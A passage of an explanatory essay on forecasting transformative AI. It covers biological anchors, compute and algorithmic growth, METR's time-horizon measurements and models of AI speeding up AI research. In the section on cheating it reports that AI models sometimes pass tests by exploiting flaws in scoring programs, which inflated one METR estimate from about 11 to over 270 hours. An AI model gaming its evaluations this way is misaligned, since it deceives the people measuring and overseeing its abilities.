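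Critics also objected to combining such different anchors. According to Epoch AI, the requirements run from about 10²⁴ FLOP at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor. David Roodman, who built the random-shock model of world output, reviewed a draft in 2020. His main criticism, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of the draft's "ecumenical" approach. The combined median depends heavily on the weight given to each anchor, and Cotra admits that these weights come partly from intuition.

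As in Kurzweil's projection, though, the dates depend more on the growth rate than on the brain estimate. The medians in the table differ by a factor of ten trillion, but the dates are only 43 years apart.

### Training compute since 2020

Cotra's forecast of raw compute has been close so far. At her projected price, $1 billion would have bought 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025, and that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

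Her forecast of growth after 2025 looks much too low. Under her assumptions about prices and spending, the compute used in the largest training run would less than double each year. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Newer models have not always used more training compute than older ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that OpenAI was getting better results from post-training, in which a model that has already learned from a large body of text is trained further on particular skills. Post-training a bigger model would have taken more experiments and more high-quality data, and OpenAI was under pressure from rivals to release something soon. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, across the industry, training models to reason brought comparable gains for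 a time at a tiny fraction of the cost.

The leading closed models of 2026 have no public compute estimates comparable to those for GPT-4 and Grok 4, so it is hard to tell whether fivefold growth has continued. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models, a measure of how badly they predict text, had improved over time during pretraining (the initial training on text), and urged other companies to do the same. But perplexity improves with both bigger runs and better methods, so outsiders would also need to know the compute used in each run to separate the two.

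### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and her estimate of it turned out to be her largest error. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes a review by John Crox that compares her assumptions with Epoch AI's data and projections. She had expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but the rate was closer to 200%, a threefold increase each year.

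Her main evidence was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 researchers could match its performance with 44 times less compute, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because, she reasoned, researchers can work directly on improving results for a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model.

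Astral Codex Ten argues that the adjustment should have gone the other way. Researchers had already found most of the easy ways to reduce compute for a task as simple as AlexNet's, whereas the hardest tasks left much more room for improvement.

If algorithms become three times more efficient each year and Cotra's other assumptions stay the same, the short-horizon run becomes affordable in 2029 instead of 2037, the medium-horizon run in 2032 instead of 2044, and the evolution run in 2041 instead of 2070. The later dates are doubtful, because algorithms would have to become ten billion times more efficient between 2020 and 2041.

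Even the current rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sets out three estimates for large language models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Gundlach and colleagues get about threefold a year from the falling prices of openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year. These figures are close, but the first is based on training compute, the second on prices and the third on an insider's judgement.

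*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a much higher estimate. "Catch-up" progress is how quickly the cost of reproducing an existing capability falls. A commenter on the post estimated that this cost falls 16- to 26-fold a year, and thought even that was probably too high. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into the training data, so a cheaper new model can match an older one's score without being as capable. The commenter also thought threefold was too low for catch-up progress, because estimates based on pretraining leave out post-training and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs.

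Distillation helps explain why catch-up progress is a poor guide to when a new capability will arrive. It lets developers imitate an existing model with less compute, but somebody has to build that model first. Grok 4 offers a rough check. If algorithms had improved 60-fold a year since 2020, its training run would have been equivalent to 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods, well above the medium-horizon median, yet Grok 4 didn't transform the world. If they improved threefold a year, the run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly a thousand times less than the short-horizon median.

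In a second paper from 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains since 2012 came from changes that help large models much more than small ones, especially the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The measured rate of improvement may therefore fall if training runs stop getting bigger.

### Cotra's later dates

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She had become more confident that scaling up deep learning would be enough, and she now thought that less capable AI could count as transformative.

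By November 2026 Cotra was working at METR and was much more worried about the near future. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". This is a weaker claim than a forecast, and she also called for far more and better evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes her reaction to a METR investigation of Anthropic. Based on her reading of the report, she thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

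Her reasons have changed along with her dates. Her recent concern is based on AI speeding up AI research, a feedback loop that the 2020 model did not include. Tom Davidson added such a loop in 2023, and his version had a median of 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 that Astral Codex Ten gives for the original.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible if the current approach to AI works, and that most of the debate is now over dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. This understates the disagreement, because in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still forecast 2050.

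### How long compute can keep growing

In Crox's comparison, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, based on Epoch AI's figures. Compute contributes 3.6-fold and algorithms the rest. If that growth continued from Grok 4's level, the largest training runs would pass the short-horizon median in 2028, the medium-horizon median around the end of 2030 and the long-horizon median in 2033. Sceptics doubt that companies can keep increasing their spending and compute so quickly.

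Epoch AI examined the physical limits in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). It estimated how large a single training run could be in 2030 if only one input were scarce:

| Scarce input | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |

Power sets the lowest limit, but it still allows a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The chip limit comes mainly from factory capacity for packaging advanced chips and making their memory. The data estimate counts images, video and other kinds of data as well as human-written text, which alone would run out sooner. All three limits are highly uncertain.

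Later work by Epoch AI makes power look like less of an obstacle, at least in the United States. Epoch argued in late 2025 that electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so companies can pay well above normal prices for gas turbines or for solar panels with batteries.

Money may be the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run cost about half a billion dollars. If training compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, the cost of the largest run rises about 3.6-fold a year and reaches $300 billion in 2030. That is roughly 1% of US GDP, the ceiling Cotra set on spending. The spending growth she assumed would not have reached that ceiling until the early 2040s. Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, compute grows by less than 50% a year.

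Growth could slow before then because larger projects take longer to build. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between the decision to invest and the finished data centre. Investors have to commit more money further ahead, before they know how well the previous generation of models will sell. New chips also take time to reach data centres in large numbers. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, expects companies won't install most units of a system Nvidia announced for 2027 until 2029.

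Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Epoch AI's 2024 report, bases his case for multi-decade timelines partly on this slowdown. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the full automation of remote work at around 2045. The compute in the largest training runs grew about a billionfold between AlexNet in 2012 and Grok 4 in 2025, and in that time AI gained a handful of major abilities, such as fluent language and some reasoning. Erdil thinks that replacing remote workers will take several more, including the ability to pursue a goal reliably over a long period. If each one needs compute to grow by a few more factors of ten, compute will run short, since Epoch AI's power limit for 2030 allows only 400 times as much as Grok 4 used.

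A slowdown in compute growth would delay the anchors that require more compute. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until mid-2030 and 2.5-fold a year after that, the long-horizon run arrives in 2037 instead of 2033, and the evolution run in 2047 instead of 2037. The short-horizon run still arrives in 2028. Limits in 2030 therefore matter little to forecasters who think AI needs only modestly more compute, but Erdil's date depends on them.

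Ord expects an appreciable slowdown sooner, from 2027. His argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies could increase it very quickly at first because it used only a small share of their compute. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI reported for Grok 4, each further increase requires far more compute. Ord also calculates that reinforcement learning produces little improvement for the compute it uses. He estimates from OpenAI's published results that a model needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to get the improvement it gains from 100 times more computation while answering.

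The latest evidence from Anthropic counts against a slowdown in 2027. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores for the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also saw no sign that a shortage of compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, although it was not confident about this. Erdil's argument is harder to test, because Anthropic could still expand its compute during this period. His date will be too late if methods keep improving quickly after compute growth slows.

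## METR's time horizons and how far they can be extended

Forecasters who rely on training compute have to guess how much useful ability it will produce. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) avoids this step by measuring the length of the tasks AI can complete. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long a skilled human would take. The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019. The AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin quotes this remark in *Against the METR graph* and disagrees with it.

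### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest tasks, such as saying which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how data should be converted to another format, then write a program that converts it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

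METR recruited professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed more than 800 attempts at tasks. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no timings.

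Each AI then tried each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands. A program scored the attempts, and METR counted each as a success or a failure. It fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes people, *h* is the AI's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 80%, or *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*).

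METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply a *β* of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would complete 96% of one-minute tasks and 22% of forty-hour tasks, so the 50% horizon is far from a sharp limit. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI can work unattended, because the calculation doesn't include the AI's own working time.

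*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple explanation for why agents succeed less often at longer tasks. An agent might have a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a larger gap, with the 50% horizon four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, so some short tasks must be hard for AI for reasons other than their length.

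### How fast the horizon is growing

METR's time horizon estimates rise from minutes to more than a working day in three years. Lee (2026) collects most of them in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and is for an early version of the model.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
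| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

People quote doubling times of three, four and seven months for METR's time horizons, mainly because they start the trend line in different years. The seven-month figure comes from Kwa and colleagues, who fitted a trend to 12 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240.

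In January 2026 METR replaced the original tasks with a larger set called Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. In the new trend, time horizons doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for models released since 2024. Fits to shorter periods are better at detecting a recent change, but they rest on fewer models, and the newest of those have the least certain horizons.

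METR also corrected a modelling error in March 2026, which cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the fastest of these rates. The correction can't account for the difference between doubling times of three months and seven months.

Another possible explanation is that some doublings are easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and estimated how hard each one was for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

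This makes the recent acceleration look more real. Between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon doubled about every six months, mostly over the range where doubling is easier. Between o1 and Opus 4.6, it doubled in a little over three months, on tasks where each doubling is harder. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon were 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be under five months.

The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Like Ord, it expected the growth of reinforcement learning to run into compute limits, and it predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. No slowdown had occurred by the autumn of 2026. On 20 November, METR released results from a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI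 Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year.

### Extending the line to a working month

Forecasters often ask when the horizon will reach 167 hours, a working month. Reaching it from 16 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, or log₂(167/16). The table shows how many months it would take to go from 16 hours to three longer horizons.

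| Doubling time | 40 hours (a week) | 167 hours (a month) | 2,000 hours (a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 months | 5 | 14 | 28 |
| 7 months | 9 | 24 | 49 |

Counting from Mythos Preview in March 2026, AI would reach a month-long horizon in January 2027, May 2027 or March 2028. Starting instead from a 40-hour horizon for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, gives April 2027. Kwa and colleagues had expected this between mid-2028 and mid-2031, so the faster growth, if it continues, brings their date forward by a year or more. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to the same three lengths, but cautions that its dates assume the trend holds and don't predict when AI will replace software products.

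Requiring a higher success rate delays the date when the time horizon reaches a month. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that reliability has been the main weakness of generative AI. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon, so it would reach a month two doublings later, or eight months at four months per doubling. Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time for both success rates (204 days and 207), which suggests that requiring 80% delays the date without changing the growth rate.

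Near-perfect reliability would take much longer. If Mythos Preview's logistic curve holds at very high success rates, its 99% horizon is about a hundredth of its 50% horizon, or roughly ten minutes. Closing that hundredfold gap would take between six and seven more doublings, or a little over two years at four months each. This estimate is rough at best, because METR has too few tasks to measure very high success rates with any confidence.

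An AI with a 167-hour horizon would complete about half of the self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person a month. This would show that AI can keep long projects on course and notice and recover from its mistakes. It would matter a great deal for the Automated Coder milestone, because much of AI research is software work.

A month-long time horizon on programming tasks would fall well short of showing that AI can do almost any cognitive task. METR has applied its method to nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, computer use and self-driving. It found growth rates generally similar to its original seven-month doubling, but the horizons themselves can differ greatly between fields. An AI that finishes month-long programming tasks might still fail at an hour of office work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that the leading models, which already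 had horizons of about an hour, couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

The people METR times also start without knowing the project. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI's results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Work that takes a contractor a month could therefore take someone who knows the code 9 to 33 hours. To match a month of an experienced employee's work, AI may need another two to four doublings, or about 9 to 17 months at four months per doubling.

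Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper, has also forecast progress beyond a month-long horizon. His simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, published in METR's *Notes* in February 2026, predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Other forecasters reach earlier dates by assuming that the doubling time shrinks as AI improves.

### Too few long tasks, and cheating

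METR can measure an AI's time horizon well only if it has some tasks that the AI usually completes and some that it usually fails. By spring 2026, it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people 16 hours or more, so a few lucky or unlucky results could move the estimate for Mythos Preview by many hours. METR called 16 hours the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

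Longer tasks are harder to time because a person has to spend a week on a week-long task, and several people have to finish it before their average is reliable. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR already relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of its tasks, because it had no valid timing or too few people succeeded. The new set of tasks extends the chart, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the lengths of the added tasks as estimates too. If experts overestimate how long the long tasks take, the newest models' horizons will be too long and growth will look too fast.

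Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together without changing the growth rate. This holds less reliably for the newest models, which are the only ones good enough for their horizons to depend on the longest tasks. An error in those tasks therefore changes the slope at the end of the trend but not the earlier part.

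Cheating can distort time horizon estimates more than any of these problems. An AI can sometimes pass a test without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The difference is more than four and a half doublings, which is larger than the step from 16 hours to a working month. METR didn't regard either figure as robust.

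### Work without a clear test

Every task in the original study had to have an answer that a program could score. Witkin cites other differences from ordinary work that METR itself lists: the AI doesn't have to deal with other people or agents, it rarely has to be careful with a limited resource, and few tasks penalize a single mistake. He also argues that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many knowledge workers.

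That claim is too strong, because Kwa and colleagues checked some of these differences. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. AI did worse on the messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but it improved at a similar rate on both. This doesn't settle the issue, because even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

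Automatic scoring can pass work that a person would reject. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of code fixes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests.

METR's November tasks include some that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful when they scored them. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America explains that progress might be slower on such tasks because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check each answer immediately, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice.

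METR had already tried a more open-ended test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and by March 2026 they had found 78 successive improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and calculated the budget at which a person would become better value than each model. These budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%.

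At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, so the best of these models did well against people on a fairly long piece of research. But this was still research in which the models could quickly find out whether an idea worked.

### Time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He estimated time horizons at 80% success of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, using figures the two companies had published about how their own researchers use AI.

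Naam compares these with the 80% horizons he would expect the models to have on METR's tasks. He infers those from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The inferred horizons are roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, which are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Both exceed the longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces, which is 4 hours. If the rule of thumb is off by one doubling for the newest models, his ratios are off by a factor of two.

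OpenAI's figures come from requests that its researchers made in the course of their work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a person and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Unlike METR, OpenAI did not time people on the same tasks. The September report also gave agents credit for some work they didn't do alone, since researchers stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

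The update in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports what agents complete on their own:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Real requests can fail for reasons that METR removes from its tasks. A researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or a tool the agent needs may be broken. Naam raised his estimate for OpenAI to 16 minutes to allow for such failures, and says the uncertainty in the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions.

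The adjustment can have a large effect at 80% success, though. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour on well-posed tasks. If 15% of all requests are bound to fail, the AI can succeed on at most 85%, and its measured 80% horizon drops to 15 minutes. A forecaster who assumed that only 5% were bound to fail would correct this to about 20 minutes, a third of the one-hour horizon on well-posed tasks.

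Part of the gap may also arise because the two methods count different people's time. METR counts the time of skilled people who are new to the project, whereas OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time its own researchers would need. Naam says this difference could be as much as tenfold, but thinks it leaves most of the gap unexplained. Adjusting for the difference of 5 to 18 times that Kwa and colleagues measured would leave a gap of about 2 to 7 times at OpenAI and 2 to 8 times at Google. The messiness of real work could plausibly explain a gap of that size.

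At OpenAI, the length of a task affects agents' success less than the kind of work does. In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate from 46% to 35%. But agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. A single time horizon for all of OpenAI's research therefore leaves out most of the variation, and it can change when researchers start using agents for different kinds of work.

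### A fixed gap or slower growth

If real work shortens horizons only by a constant factor, Naam's critique pushes the forecast dates back but leaves the growth rate unchanged. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam accepts this, and says that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. His stronger claim is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

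OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. A logistic curve through the two results for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The curve for October gives 2.2 hours and 16 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon would need 19 months. These growth rates lead to very different dates for a month-long horizon:

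| OpenAI's internal tasks | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, growth since March | 2.2 hours | 5 months | 2029 |
| 80% success, METR's growth rate | 16 minutes | 4 months | 2029 |
| 80% success, growth since March | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

The date in the last row is very sensitive to small changes in the results. Both results come from tasks of at least two hours, so the 16-minute estimate depends on extending the curve far beyond the data. If agents had completed 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes and its doubling time six months. A lower success rate on long tasks raises the estimated success rate on short ones because it makes the curve steeper. Results for short tasks, where success is closer to 80%, would give a much more reliable estimate.

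The 50% horizon is closer to the tasks that OpenAI reports on, and its growth has slowed only modestly. It grew 2.6-fold in seven months, whereas at METR's latest rate it would have grown nearly fourfold. Even this comparison is uncertain, because researchers change what they ask agents to do as the agents improve. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives the same warning about its success rates. These rates will understate agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder work, and overstate it if researchers learn which requests are likely to work.

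The same article reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the ECI since August 2025. By Naam's rule of thumb, that should double the 80% horizon every three to four months. Benchmark scores have therefore kept rising at the pace METR's trend implies, so if real work is falling behind, the cause must be something the benchmarks don't measure.

Kwa and colleagues found that AI improved just as quickly on messier tasks, which suggests a fixed gap between messier and cleaner tasks. Other evidence points to slower growth outside the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the clearest signs of acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much. Research needs both kinds of work. If AI gets better at judging research directions more slowly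 than it gets better at writing code, people will still have to make those judgements after AI can do a month of programming, and METR's main trend line will give too early a date for full automation.

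## Economic models of AI that improves AI

Even if AI takes over AI research completely, progress won't necessarily speed up. The best-known argument that it will speed up comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", in a passage that Ord quotes.

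Good's argument needs a premise he left out, that improvements don't get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Suppose each machine works twice as fast as the one that designed it. If each new design takes one and a half times as much work as the last, each generation takes three quarters as long as the one before. If each design takes three times as much work, each generation takes 50% longer, and progress slows even though the machines keep improving. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good and build a model to work out which case applies to AI.

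### Adding AI to a model of research

They start with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe research in general. For AI, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *L* is the amount of research labour:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

The exponent *λ* sets how much extra labour helps, and *β* sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides of Jones's equation by *A* gives the growth rate, *L*^λ *A*^(−β). If *β* is positive, the growth rate for a team of fixed size falls over time. It rises only if *β* is negative, which makes the exponent on *A* in the original equation greater than 1.

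That exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. Economists have found it to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have kept growing steadily only by putting more and more effort into research. Estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1.

More capable AI models also help researchers find better algorithms. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.3%, the elasticity around the loop is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

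Cunningham and colleagues add the two routes together to get a total elasticity, *E*. Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. It requires

$$E = \varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here *C* is AI capability, *Ȧ* is *dA/dt*, and each *ε* is the elasticity of the first quantity in its subscript with respect to the second. Doubling *A* multiplies *Ȧ* by 2^*E*, so it multiplies the growth rate, *Ȧ*/*A*, by 2^(*E*−1). This factor is greater than 1 only if *E* is greater than 1, which is why the threshold is 1.

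The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes with the loop of 0.6 and with loops of 1 and 1.4. The first doubling takes eight months in each case. The elasticity for existing algorithms is zero, so the AI loop accounts for all of *E*.

| Doubling of efficiency | *E* = 0.6 | *E* = 1 | *E* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Second | 10.6 | 8 | 6.1 |
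| Third | 13.9 | 8 | 4.6 |
| Fourth | 18.4 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Total for a 16-fold gain | 51 months | 32 months | 22 months |

With an *E* of 1.4, efficiency would reach infinity after 33 months. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for such growth. They don't expect elasticities to stay constant, though, so an acceleration could start and then die out.

A loop below 1 can still make progress much faster if companies keep adding researchers and chips. In Jones's equation with steadily growing labour, a loop of 0.6 eventually makes efficiency grow 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI's help. A loop of 0.5 would double the growth rate, so the doubled rate of improvement that METR found at Anthropic is compatible with a loop well below 1.

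### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite their condition as a product of three numbers that has to exceed 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is set at 1.

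The second number measures how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. Across models, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute.

The last number is how much each ECI point raises research effort. It has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product to exceed 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

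The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed experienced programmers down. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4.

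OpenAI has reported that its models gain slightly more than 15 points a year. Over 15 points, research productivity is multiplied by 8.1 if it grows 15% per point, but by 3.6 if it grows 9%. At 9%, the loop's strength is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, as in the slowest column of the table.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the 9% could be wrong in either direction. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, while the calculation used a different model's ECI score. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which works out to only 2% to 4% per point over 16 points.

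But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the return there would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain as the 9%, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Their paper cites estimates from 2.5-fold a year, for pretraining at the largest scales, to tenfold a year, for pretraining and post-training together. If everything else in the calculation stays the same, the threshold changes as follows:

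| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9% would already be enough. A gain of 15 points a year on the index corresponds to a tenfold increase in effective compute. Algorithms contributed a threefold gain if the leading models' training compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, but nearly all of the tenfold increase if training compute has hardly grown. We can't determine which row is right from the index alone, and companies no longer publish the figures that would settle it.

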